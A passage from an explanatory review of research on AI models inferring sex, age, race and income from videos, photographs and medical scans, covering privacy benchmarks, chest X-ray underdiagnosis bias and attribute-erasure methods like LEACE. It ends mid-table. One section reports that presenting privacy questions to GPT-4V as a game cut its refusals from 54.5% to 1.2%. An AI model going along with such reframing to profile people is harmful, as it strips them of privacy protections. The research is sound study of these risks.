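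However, the models could answer "unknown", and their accuracy figures exclude those responses. GPT-4o mini scored 77% on occupation from single frames, compared with 30% for people, but it named an occupation in only 3.5% of cases. People could also answer "unknown" but did so only for location.

The next table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, which processed the full videos and answered more often than most models. The last column counts an unanswered question as a miss.

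| Attribute | People | Model, when it answered | Left unanswered | Model, out of all videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67% | 79% | 26% | 59% |
| Age group | 56% | 50% | 19% | 40% |
| Education | 38% | 36% | 29% | 25% |
| Marital status | 48% | 67% | 63% | 24% |
| Income band | 23% | 18% | 26% | 14% |
| Location | 31% | 37% | 26% | 28% |
| Occupation | 30% | 35% | 24% | 27% |

The last column puts the model at a disadvantage, because it left some videos unanswered while people got credit for lucky guesses. Random guesses on those videos would have given it about 72% on gender, slightly better than people, but it would still have been well behind them on age. Another model, Qwen-VL-Plus, answered nearly every question except those about marital status, and did about as well as people on education, income and occupation.

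People also saw only about 100 of the 508 videos (there were 600 human judgements, six for each video), so they and the models didn't judge the same set. These results suggest that the models of 2025 were roughly as good as a student paid to guess (the human guessers had an average age of 23). That may be good enough for someone who wants to profile a million accounts.

Income was as hard to infer here as from the Reddit photographs. Neither people nor Qwen-VL-Max did much better than the 17% accuracy expected from guessing at random among the six income bands.

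Many of the inferences rely on stereotypes. In one case, the model inferred that a video's maker was a woman from slow, low shots of stone railings and reflections in water, and that she was single because no companion appeared. The model's explanations are also unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues blurred out objects and asked again, blurring people lowered accuracy for occupation, age and gender by five to seven percentage points, as expected. But blurring mobile phones, which the model had cited as important evidence of location, raised its accuracy on location by nearly nine points.

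### Age, ethnicity and health when the person is visible

Models can infer sex and age much more easily when they have pictures of the person. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six models on synthetic social-media profiles, with and without the images. Adding images to the text raised the average score for age from 7 to 44, and the gain for sex was also particularly large. Every model scored below 6 on income, but the people were invented, so their incomes were only as visible as the designers made them.

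General models are still much worse at estimating age than dedicated software. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as correct if it is within five years. Gemini was correct for 40% to 66% of people, depending on age group. An age-estimation program with an average error of 3.1 years, the best that NIST measured on visa photographs, would be correct for about 80% of people if its errors follow a bell curve. Three open models (Gemma, Qwen and Phi) were correct for only 8% to 32% of people aged 70 or over. All the models were about equally accurate for men and women.

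In the same study, the models estimated skin type on a six-point scale, and answers within one point counted as correct. Qwen answered "Type 3" for 96% of people, an answer that counted as correct for anyone from Type 2 to Type 4. Gemini's answers varied more and were correct for at least 78% of people of each skin type. Skin type is different from ethnicity, and none of these studies measures how well general models guess ethnicity from ordinary photographs. Tömekçe and colleagues left out race and mental health on ethical grounds.

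Tsaprazlis and colleagues asked people whether various attributes could be inferred from a photograph at all. For the more subjective attributes, including ethnicity, pairs of people agreed only 55% to 68% of the time. Models were less likely than people to report that ethnicity could be inferred, but this might reflect caution from safety training rather than inability.

For health, people agreed over 90% of the time about whether a photograph contained medical information. But none of these benchmarks tests whether a model can diagnose somebody from a holiday picture, which is very different from recognising a hospital wristband.

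Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, also asked models whether attributes were visible, rather than what their values were. They tested three small open models on 8,000 photographs, using a list of 67 attributes. The models agreed most about age group and gender, but they reported attributes as visible too often. The researchers checked 50 photographs in which all three models had reported a visible gender and the original human labeller had not. The models were right in 18% of these photographs, and most of the others showed statues, drawings or dolls. For age group, the models were right 64% of the time, so the labeller had often missed a real person.

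### How often do models refuse?

Companies train their models to decline some questions about people in images. When Tömekçe and colleagues asked GPT-4V such questions plainly, it refused 54.5% of the time and got only 20.6% of the labels right. When they presented the task as a game, refusals dropped to 1.2% and accuracy rose to 76%. Refusals explain only part of the difference, because GPT-4V was right less than half the time even on the plain questions it answered.

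In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested over 50 newer models in English and Chinese. Their benchmark covers 36 kinds of private information, including faces, medical records, bank details and home addresses. It mainly tests whether a model can link scattered pieces of information to one person, rather than guess that person's sex or age. To test this linking, they invented 40 people and made ten images of each. A model might have to decide whether two pictures show the same person, or link a face to a place and then that place to an identity.

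| Model | Refused | Right, out of all questions | Right, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 1% | 87% | 88% |
| Llama 4 | 0% | 84% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 83% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 56% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 46% | 91% |

GPT-5 has the lowest overall score only because it refused so often. (The paper gives its refusal rate as 45% in one place and about 50% in another, and the higher figure fits the other two columns better.) When it answered, it did as well as any other model, though it may have declined the harder questions. It refused 56% of the time in Chinese and 43% in English. It also refused more often when it spent longer on the question, with a refusal rate of 30% on its lowest reasoning setting and 68% on its highest.

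Models also refused more often to infer biological and social traits than details that identify an individual, such as documents. A refusal protects people only from users of that model. Anyone can download Qwen3-VL, which hardly ever refuses, and its smallest version in the test did about as well as one eight times its size. This is one reason some researchers work on altering the photograph instead, as in *Who Can See Through You* (2025).

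A high score for linking pictures of only forty people doesn't show that a model could pick a stranger out of millions. As with matching chest X-rays, false matches become a much bigger problem as the archive grows.

### Can a general model read sex, age or race from a scan?

Networks trained for the task can tell men's retinas from women's, but tests so far suggest that general models can't. If they could, anyone with a retinal photograph and an internet connection could use one to infer the person's sex.

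*LMOD+* (2025), a benchmark for eye images, tested whether general and medical models could identify a patient's sex and age group. The best score for sex was 51%, with equal numbers of men and women in the test. Ten models scored exactly 50%, the score a model gets by giving the same answer for everyone. Three scored zero, probably because they gave no usable answer, since guessing would get about half right. Age scores were also mostly close to guessing. But these models were small and are now old, and the study has no sex or age score for GPT-4o, the strongest model in it.

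Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography*, tested much stronger models in March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5.3, Grok 4.1 and ERNIE 5.0. They gave each model X-rays of 50 broken wrists five times. Accuracy for sex ranged from 43.6% to 64.4%, compared with 56% for always answering "male". With only 50 patients, even the best score could be due to chance. Average age errors ranged from 13 to 21 years. A companion study of hand X-rays, *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, also found that accuracy for sex was close to chance for most models and that age errors exceeded ten years for all of them.

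None of these three studies tested whether the models could infer race. The models had no labelled examples to learn from, and ophthalmologists also performed at chance on retinal images before their short lesson. The results don't cover the stronger models that the companies have released since March 2026.

A model may encode a patient's sex or age even if it can't name them when asked, just as the chest X-ray models encoded sex, age and race without labels for them. The poor guesses in the hand study therefore don't show that a model isn't using sex or age to find fractures, though the study treats them as reassuring on that point. To find out whether a general model's diagnoses could depend on a patient's sex, researchers would have to probe its internal features, which they can do with open models but not through a chat window.

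## Do diagnostic models use these attributes, and are patients harmed?

Nearly any model that processes chest X-rays has access to information about race, sex and age. This matters more when models work less well for some groups, as *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found. The models it tested classified sick patients as healthy more often if the patients were female, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or on Medicaid.

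The team trained models on the Boston, Stanford and National Institutes of Health (NIH) archives separately, and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 X-rays. Each model scored every X-ray for "no finding", meaning it showed none of the listed diseases, and a single threshold turned the score into a yes or a no.

The underdiagnosis rate is the share of sick patients' X-rays that the model labels "no finding". (The paper calls this a false-positive rate, because wrongly answering "yes" to "no finding" means missing an illness.)

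The team could compare race and insurance only in Boston. Lotfinia and colleagues later reanalysed the figures and found a gap of 12.2 percentage points in underdiagnosis rates between the best and worst of four groups defined by race and sex. Chance would produce a gap of about 2 to 4 points.

The models often missed disease even more frequently in patients who belonged to two of the affected groups. They missed it more often in Hispanic women than in White women, and most often in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. Rates of missed disease were also highest among women and younger patients at Stanford, but among men and people over 80 in the NIH archive. However, that archive contains few people over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

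The groups whose illnesses were missed more often generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this to mean that the models are biased towards labelling these patients healthy, because a model that was simply less accurate for them would make more errors of both kinds.

### Could the labels or the mix of patients explain the gap?

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* that the study could not distinguish a biased model from biased data. The groups differ in age and in how often they are ill. At Stanford, 9% of the X-rays of Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% for Black women under 40. Using one threshold for everybody will then produce different error rates between groups, even if disease looks the same in all of them.

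The labels are also unreliable. Software extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and in a check against radiologists it scored as low as 0.76 for "no finding" on a scale where 1 is perfect. Suppose the software wrongly marks 10% of healthy X-rays as diseased. A perfect model would call those X-rays healthy and appear to miss disease. In Boston, about 31% of White patients' X-rays and 38% of Black patients' have no finding, so the model would appear to miss disease in 4.3% of White patients labelled sick and 5.8% of Black patients labelled sick. Label errors can therefore create a gap where none exists, but the gap in this example is only 1.5 points, much smaller than 12.

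Doctors' own mistakes would have the opposite effect. If doctors overlook disease in Black patients and write "no finding", a model that copies them looks accurate, and a model that correctly detects the disease appears to raise false alarms. The test labels come from the same doctors as the training labels, so testing against them can't reveal the problem. The true gap in underdiagnosis could therefore be larger than the measured one.

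In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, the preprint of their probing study, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) tested how much the mix of patients affects the racial gap in missed diagnoses. They set each model's threshold so that 20% of sick patients overall would get a "no finding" label. Among sick Black patients, the rate was 23% at Stanford and 25% in Boston. When the team redrew the test sets so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates, the gap disappeared at Stanford and shrank in Boston.

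They also tested the Boston model on Stanford patients and the Stanford model on Boston patients. The gaps stayed about the same, which suggests that they come more from the patients in the test set than from what the model learned in training.

The mix of patients did not explain every difference. Even in the redrawn test sets, the models detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) less often in Black patients at both hospitals. At Stanford, they were also worse at telling Black patients who had it from those who didn't.

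Missed diagnoses can harm patients even if the mix of patients explains why some groups have more of them. If younger people tend to have milder disease, and models miss mild disease, younger people will go untreated more often. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that hospitals should want equal underdiagnosis rates across groups even where disease rates differ.

### Why a probe can't show what a model uses

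A probe shows that a model's features contain information about race. The model's last layer makes the diagnosis by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results, and a probe does the same with different weights. Suppose a model has only two features, x₁ and x₂, and that

disease score = x₁ + x₂

race score = x₁ − x₂

Consider a model that computes a disease score, x₁ + x₂, from two features whose difference, x₁ − x₂, indicates race. Patients with features (3, 1) and (1, 3) both get a disease score of 4, but their race scores are +2 and −2. A probe could read race perfectly from this model, although race doesn't affect the diagnosis. If the disease score were 2x₁ + x₂ instead, the two patients would score 7 and 5, so the race information would affect the diagnosis, but the probe would be just as accurate.

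Glocker and colleagues therefore looked in other ways for signs that models use these attributes. They trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together, and it detected disease about as well as a network trained on disease alone, so the race and sex labels had not helped. When they plotted the features, the directions that separated racial groups were mostly unrelated to the direction that separated sick patients from healthy ones. Younger patients, however, clustered with healthy ones. Scores for pleural effusion were also shifted slightly for Black patients, which fits the gap that remained after resampling. The researchers warn that this kind of inspection can miss weak links.

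*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* describes a more direct test on the Boston X-rays. The researchers took features from six frozen models and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from an attribute such as sex. They then retrained a simple classifier on what was left and measured how much worse it detected ten kinds of finding.

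| Attribute | How well a probe reads it (AUC) | AUC lost in detecting disease without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

A probe could read sex more easily than any other attribute, but sex was among the least useful. Heart failure was the most useful, although it was harder to read. The loss for age, which a probe could also read well, was 0.012. The size of the loss depended mainly on how closely the attribute was associated with the findings in that hospital's records, which accounted for about half of the variation.

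This is good evidence that a high probe score is a poor guide to whether a model uses race, but weaker evidence that models don't use it. A small neural network could still predict race from the cleaned features with an AUC of 0.91, so the subtraction had removed only the simplest form of the information. The retrained classifier could also have made up for the loss with other features correlated with race. Hospitals often fine-tune the whole network, which might change what it relies on.

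### Do models that encode more make more unequal errors?

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 3,456 models they had trained on the Boston X-rays, using different diseases, training methods and settings. They measured how well a probe could read an attribute from each model, and they calculated the model's fairness gap, here the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients missed. The gaps between age groups were as large as 30 percentage points.

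Models that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger gaps.

| Model's task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race together | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are strong, but the abstract goes beyond the evidence in saying they confirm that the models use demographic shortcuts. Some training settings might both strengthen the encoding and widen the gap, without one causing the other. The paper itself acknowledges that a model can encode an attribute without using it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* addresses the causal question more directly. Its method, *shortcut testing*, involves training networks on the disease and the attribute together and examining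 how the fairness measures change as the encoding changes.

These results and those of the subtraction experiment could both be right, because the comparisons were different. The subtraction experiment compared different attributes within the same models and found that the best-encoded attribute isn't the most used, whereas Yang's team compared different models on the same attribute. In both, models used age.

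A model's origin matters too. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) examined a foundation model, a general-purpose network that its developers had trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Hospitals are meant to add a small classifier for the disease they want to detect. The team added one using Stanford X-rays and compared the result with an ordinary network trained only on Stanford X-rays.

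Glocker and colleagues tested whether the main patterns in each network's features differed by sex or race, and found significant differences in 10 of 12 comparisons for the foundation model and 4 of 12 for the ordinary one. Compared with its average performance, the foundation model did 6.8% to 7.8% worse for women on "no finding" and 10.7% to 11.6% worse for Black patients on pleural effusion. It also did worse than the ordinary network overall, so part of the problem may be that its features suit this task poorly. In RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), Glocker said, "Dataset size alone does not guarantee a better or fairer model."

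### Fair in Boston, unfair elsewhere

Yang and colleagues also used training methods meant to shrink the gaps, for example by giving more weight to small groups or by penalising features that reveal a patient's group. These methods worked well on the Boston images, with little loss of accuracy. The team then tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

The models that were most accurate in Boston were also the most accurate elsewhere, but the fairest models in Boston were often not the fairest elsewhere. For pleural effusion, the correlation between a model's fairness gap between age groups in Boston and the same gap elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lung and groups defined by both sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be the least fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of disease and attribute,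 five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

The new gap is simple to break down:

gap at new hospital = gap at old hospital + (change in group A's error rate − change in group B's)

One model trained at Stanford missed disease about equally often in men and women there. When researchers tested the unchanged model in Boston, its miss rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of about 3 points. No test at Stanford alone would have predicted this gap.

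When the team had to choose a model using only Boston data, the model that encoded the attribute least had smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than the model with the smallest gap in Boston. This is some of the better evidence that encoding matters, because the gaps were measured on patients from outside the training data. But the result is an average over many settings, so it is a poor guide to any single hospital.

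### How equal accuracy can produce unequal errors

Two groups can have the same AUC but very different error rates. Suppose that scores in group A follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average is 0 for healthy people and 2 for sick people. In group B, every score is 0.3 higher. The model classifies anyone who scores above 1 as sick.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
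| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Healthy people called sick | 16% | 24% |
| Sick people missed | 16% | 10% |

The AUC compares sick and healthy people within a group, so adding the same amount to everyone's score in that group doesn't change it. But the threshold stays the same, so group B gets more false alarms and group A gets more missed illness. Raising the threshold to 1.3 for group B would make the error rates equal without a new model.

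Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether real models behave like this. They trained a simple classifier on each frozen network for each of 13 chest X-ray findings, and gave each classifier a single threshold. The main set had 117 classifiers built on publicly available networks. A second set had 299, built on 22 networks the team had trained and one with random parameters. The table shows how many classifiers had a statistically significant difference between racial groups. Here a false positive has its usual meaning, a false alarm.

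| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| 117 classifiers, difference in AUC | 0 | 0 |
| 117 classifiers, difference in false-positive rate | 107 | 54 |
| 299 classifiers, difference in AUC | 0 | 0 |
| 299 classifiers, difference in false-positive rate | 259 | 140 |

In the main set, the typical gap in false alarms for every 100 X-rays without the finding in question was 12 in Boston and 6 at Stanford. When the team compared only X-rays with the same view and patients of similar age, 88 of the 117 classifiers still showed a significant gap. Balancing the races in the underlying network's training data made hardly any difference.

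Patient groups with fewer false alarms usually had more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical classifier raised a false alarm on 13% of healthy X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28% from White patients, but it missed disease in 50% of sick Hispanic patients and 30% of sick White patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found the same trade-off.

A difference that isn't significant may still exist. In Boston the typical gap in AUC was 0.06, but only a gap above about 0.08 would have been significant, so the study could have overlooked a fairly serious difference. The differences between races in missed disease were not significant at either hospital, possibly because there were fewer sick patients to count.

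The result also doesn't show that the models ignore race, because a model that used race as a shortcut could produce exactly this pattern. In the Boston data, Black patients' X-rays are more often free of disease than White patients', and the odds of disease are about 1.36 times higher for White patients. Suppose a model recognises race and lowers Black patients' scores by the amount that this difference justifies. With sick and healthy people two standard deviations apart, as in the example above, the right amount is

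ln(1.36) / 2 ≈ 0.15

The model would then miss 20% of sick Black patients instead of 16%, and raise false alarms for 12% of healthy ones instead of 16%. It would rank patients slightly better when both groups are pooled, and its AUC within each group would still be 0.92. Comparing AUCs alone would therefore not reveal the additional missed diagnoses.

The subtraction experiment has the same limitation. Removing information about race didn't narrow the gap in AUC, but shifting all of one group's scores up or down doesn't affect that gap. A better test would check whether removing the information narrows the gap in false alarms or missed disease at a shared threshold.

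Whatever the cause, adjusting the threshold is a sensible first step because it is easy to do. But Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues give good reasons not to set a separate threshold for each group. The hospital would need to know every patient's race, which people don't always report in the same way. Four racial groups, two sexes and four age bands would require 32 thresholds, some based on very few patients. If the model is less accurate for one group, equalizing the false positive and false negative rates could mean deliberately making it worse for another. Setting a threshold for each X-ray view, as Lotter did, avoids some of these problems.

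### When is it right to use sex or age?

Doctors routinely use age and sex in diagnosis. Breast cancer is far more common in women, and Yang and colleagues give it as a case where a model shouldn't ignore sex. Many chest X-ray findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid buildup, are more common in older people. A model that gives these findings a higher probability in older patients is doing roughly what a good doctor would do.

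Even a medically reasonable use of age can harm young people with heart disease. A model that lowers its scores for young people because few of them are ill will miss more of those who are. In Yang's experiments with uncorrected models for enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by about 20 percentage points between people aged 18 to 40 and people over 80.

Race is harder to justify than age as a clue to disease. Ageing affects the heart in much the same way in Boston and Hanoi, but Yang and colleagues note that race's connection with disease may run through factors such as income, which vary between places and over time. Black patients' X-rays in Boston may be healthier partly because those patients are two to five years younger on average. At a hospital where Black patients arrive later and sicker, a model that had learned to lower their scores would underestimate their disease,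 which is the most harmful kind of error.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model should rely on an attribute only as much as the attribute itself affects the disease. This is a good principle but hard to apply, because researchers would first have to separate the effect of sex or age from the effects of everything correlated with it in the data.

A doctor may also count a patient's age twice if they don't know that the model has already allowed for it. Suppose the patient's symptoms suggest a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4, and the patient's youth halves the odds to 1 to 8, or about 11%. If the model has already made this adjustment and the doctor makes it again, the odds fall to 1 to 16, or about 6%. Entering age openly as a separate input would at least make this mistake easier to avoid.

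A result can be less trustworthy for one group than another even when the model's error rates are the same for both. Suppose a model misses 16% of sick people and raises false alarms for 16% of healthy people in every group. If 10% of young patients and 40% of old ones are sick, a "healthy" result will be wrong for about 2% of the young patients who get one and 11% of the old ones. When Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured the share of "healthy" results that were wrong, women and younger people did better than men and older people, the reverse of their main result. When disease rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can equalise all of these error rates at once, so a hospital has to decide which errors matter most. For a model used to decide who sees a doctor first, missed illness seems to matter most.

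### Has anyone measured harm to patients?

The studies above all ran models on stored X-rays and compared the output with labels. None followed patients to find out whether a wrong result delayed treatment or made anyone sicker.

The harm from a missed illness depends on how the hospital uses the model. If the hospital uses it to set the order in which radiologists read X-rays, a sick patient misclassified as healthy has to wait longer. If the hospital uses it to choose which X-rays to leave unread, the illness may go unnoticed. If a radiologist reads every X-ray promptly anyway, the error may do no harm, unless the radiologist trusts the model too much.

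The fair comparison is with current care, in which doctors' errors are also unequal. In a skin cancer study that Lotfinia and colleagues reanalysed, the share of cancers that dermatologists detected differed by 44 percentage points between skin tones, although the smaller group had only 48 cancers. For chest X-rays, Yang and colleagues found larger gaps between patient groups for CheXzero than for the radiologists they tested. This is a reason for concern about CheXzero, but it does not prove that a radiologist working with a model would be less fair than one working alone.

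Information about products on sale is scarce. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed published tests of commercial radiology software to see how often they report results by sex, age, and race or ethnicity. In Osaka Metropolitan University's announcement, Walston called the reporting "inadequate for estimating subgroup bias" because studies don't describe their patients well enough or give results for each group. So a hospital often can't tell from the published evidence whether a product has a gap like the one in the research models.

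Evidence on patient outcomes is also lacking, as the title of AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* indicates. (The FDA is the American regulator.) The article reports that a third of radiology trials excluded pregnant women and nearly all excluded children. Children and teenagers are among the patients Seyyed-Kalantari's models missed most often.

The same article describes a proposal from the MIT Critical Data team for testing in stages, ending with trials of at least 2,000 patients at several hospitals that report results for each group. That would be a big improvement, but 2,000 patients may be too few to detect unequal treatment. If 10% of them have the disease and a fifth are Black, the trial will include about 40 sick Black patients and 160 other sick patients. With a miss rate of around 20%, the margin of error on the difference between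 the two groups' miss rates would be about 14 percentage points, larger than the 12-point gap in Boston.

Hospitals can also test a model on their own stored X-rays before they use it. Haoran Zhang, who worked on both the underdiagnosis study and the 2024 one, recommends this in Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, because a developer's assurance of fairness may not apply to another hospital's patients. A large hospital could include far more sick patients in such a test than a trial of 2,000 would. The hospital would also need someone to check the labels, or the test would repeat any mistakes its doctors had made.

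## Can the information be removed from images or models?

A diagnostic model with no information about a patient's race, sex or age could not use them as shortcuts. Researchers have tried to remove this information from training data, from X-rays and from the internal features of trained models. Other software edits everyday photographs to hide it before people share them. A good method should hide the attribute even from a newer model, or from one trained on the altered images, without removing much useful information.

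### Searching the training data for shortcuts

Photographs of skin from a cancer clinic often include a ruler, which doctors use to track a tumour's growth. If photographs from a general clinic lack one, a network trained on both sets can learn to associate rulers with cancer. The example comes from The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, an August 2026 article about a program called G-AUDIT. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built it to find such problems before anyone trains a model.

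Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain how it works. For each attribute recorded with the images, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph, the program calculates two scores. Utility measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis:

utility = H(diagnosis) − H(diagnosis | attribute)

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image alone. An attribute can only be a shortcut if it has both. Where the disease itself changes the image, the program trains a separate network for each diagnosis, so that the network can't guess the attribute by detecting the disease.

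The team ran the program on a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, labelled as cancerous or harmless.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The most worrying attributes are the year and the image's original size, which probably indicate the clinic or camera. The network could predict the original size even though the team had shrunk all the images to the same size before the test. Skin colour had no utility, meaning that it doesn't help predict who has cancer in this collection, but a model could still be less accurate on dark skin.

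To estimate how much a shortcut could hurt a model's performance, the team added an artificial mark to the images, made it as informative about the diagnosis as the real attributes, and trained a model on them. They then tested the model on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis, and its AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a new clinic would rarely reverse a pattern completely.

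G-AUDIT can check only recorded attributes, so it would miss the rulers unless the dataset listed them. An expert must also judge the results, because some attributes with high scores, such as age, may have a real medical connection with the disease. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for a particular shortcut, such as image sharpness, without a record of it. These networks detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

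An audit doesn't remove anything, so researchers still have to collect better data or discard images until the groups match. Delavari and colleagues discarded more than two-thirds of their retinal photographs to match their groups.

### Changing the X-ray

Sutariya and Petersen tested three ways of preparing chest X-rays before training. Masking blacks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping keeps only a rectangle that contains the lungs. The third method evens out the contrast in small tiles across the image. For each method, they trained a disease model on Boston X-rays and probed it for race. The table shows the AUCs.

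| Preparation | Race, Boston | Race, Stanford | Diagnosis, Boston | Diagnosis, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

The paper recommends cropping, which lowered the race score at Stanford and barely affected diagnosis. But the effect is small, and it may not mean that the model encoded less about race. The probe was trained on Boston images, where cropping made no difference, and the Stanford images were used only for testing. The probe may have transferred less well to Stanford after cropping, and a new one trained on Stanford images might recover the lost accuracy. Masking lowered the race score most but also harmed diagnosis most, so it may have made the features worse for every purpose.

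Lower race scores didn't reliably make the models fairer either. Without preparation, the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups at Stanford was 0.078. It was 0.079 with masking, 0.068 with cropping and 0.071 with the contrast method, which had not changed the race score.

Masking and cropping cannot remove information from the part of the image that doctors need. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study of masking in chest X-rays and retinal photographs, similarly argues that a network can focus on the correct region and still take a shortcut by using the wrong feature there.

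### Training against an adversary

Another approach is to train the model so that its features don't reveal the attribute. In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from the diagnostic model's features. The researchers then adjust the diagnostic model to minimise

disease loss − λ × adversary's loss

A loss measures how wrong a network's predictions are, so the formula rewards the model for diagnosing disease correctly and for making the adversary fail. The two networks train in turns. A larger λ hides the attribute more thoroughly but usually makes diagnosis less accurate, because some features that reveal age or sex also help detect disease.

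This method only teaches the model to defeat the adversary it trained with, so a larger network, or a new one trained afterwards on the finished features, may still detect the attribute. Yang and colleagues' fairness corrections, some of which penalised features that reveal a patient's group, also often failed to keep the error gaps small at new hospitals.

Restricting the adversary to linear predictors makes the problem easier to analyse. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes one such method, RLACE, as a game between a linear predictor and a transformation of the features. The linear case also has an exact solution that doesn't involve a game.

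### How LEACE erases an attribute

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, edits the features of a finished model without retraining it. Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced it in *LEACE* (2023). Suppose that the attribute has two values, such as male and female. Let *x* be the list of features for one image, *μ* the average list, and *δ* the difference between the two groups' averages. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. LEACE replaces *x* with

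r(x) = x − [w · (x − μ)] δ, where w = Σ⁻¹δ / (δ · Σ⁻¹δ)

The part in square brackets is a score for the attribute, scaled so that the two groups' average scores differ by exactly 1. Subtracting that many copies of *δ* therefore makes the groups' average features equal. Other linear edits could do the same, but this one changes the features least, as measured by the average squared change. For attributes with more than two categories, the general formula is

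r(x) = x − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (x − μ)

where P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled features vary with the attribute.

Here is an example with two features and four patients.

| Patient | Features before | Features after |
|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | (3, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Man 2 | (−1, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| Woman 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Woman 2 | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Before the edit, subtracting the second feature from the first gives 1 for both men and −1 for both women, so a linear formula identifies sex perfectly. The men's average is (1, 0) and the women's is (−1, 0), so *δ* is (2, 0). The score in square brackets is half the first feature minus half the second, which is 0.5 for each man and −0.5 for each woman. LEACE therefore lowers the first feature by 1 for the men and raises it by 1 for the women, and both averages become (0, 0). Setting the first feature to zero for everyone would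 also have made the averages equal, but the average squared change would have been 3.5 instead of 1.

The guarantee follows from the equal averages. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the features, so both groups now get the same average score whatever the weights. The usual losses are convex, so spreading a group's scores around their average can never lower the group's average loss. A linear classifier trained in the usual way therefore can't do better than giving everyone the same score.

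A linear rule can still predict sex despite this guarantee. In the example, calling a patient male if the first feature is above 1.5 gets three of the four right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to calculate the averages and covariances. A probe's score of 0.5 on those data is therefore no evidence that the method will work on new patients.

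LEACE can edit a new patient's features without using their sex as an input. A variant that uses the true label can make a smaller edit, but EleutherAI, an AI research group, warns in *Oracle LEACE* that this can make more information available to non-linear methods, because the edit itself depends on the label.

### What a non-linear classifier can still recover

In the example, both men end up further from the centre than both women. A rule that classifies a patient as male if the first feature is above 1.5 or below −1.5 is right every time. This rule isn't linear, but a small neural network can easily learn it.

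The same thing happens with real X-rays. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the features that two frozen models extracted from Stanford X-rays. BiomedCLIP is a general biomedical model, and RAD-DINO was built for radiology. The table shows how well probes trained after the erasure could predict each attribute (AUC).

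| Model | Attribute | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after | Small network, before | Small network, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Sex | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
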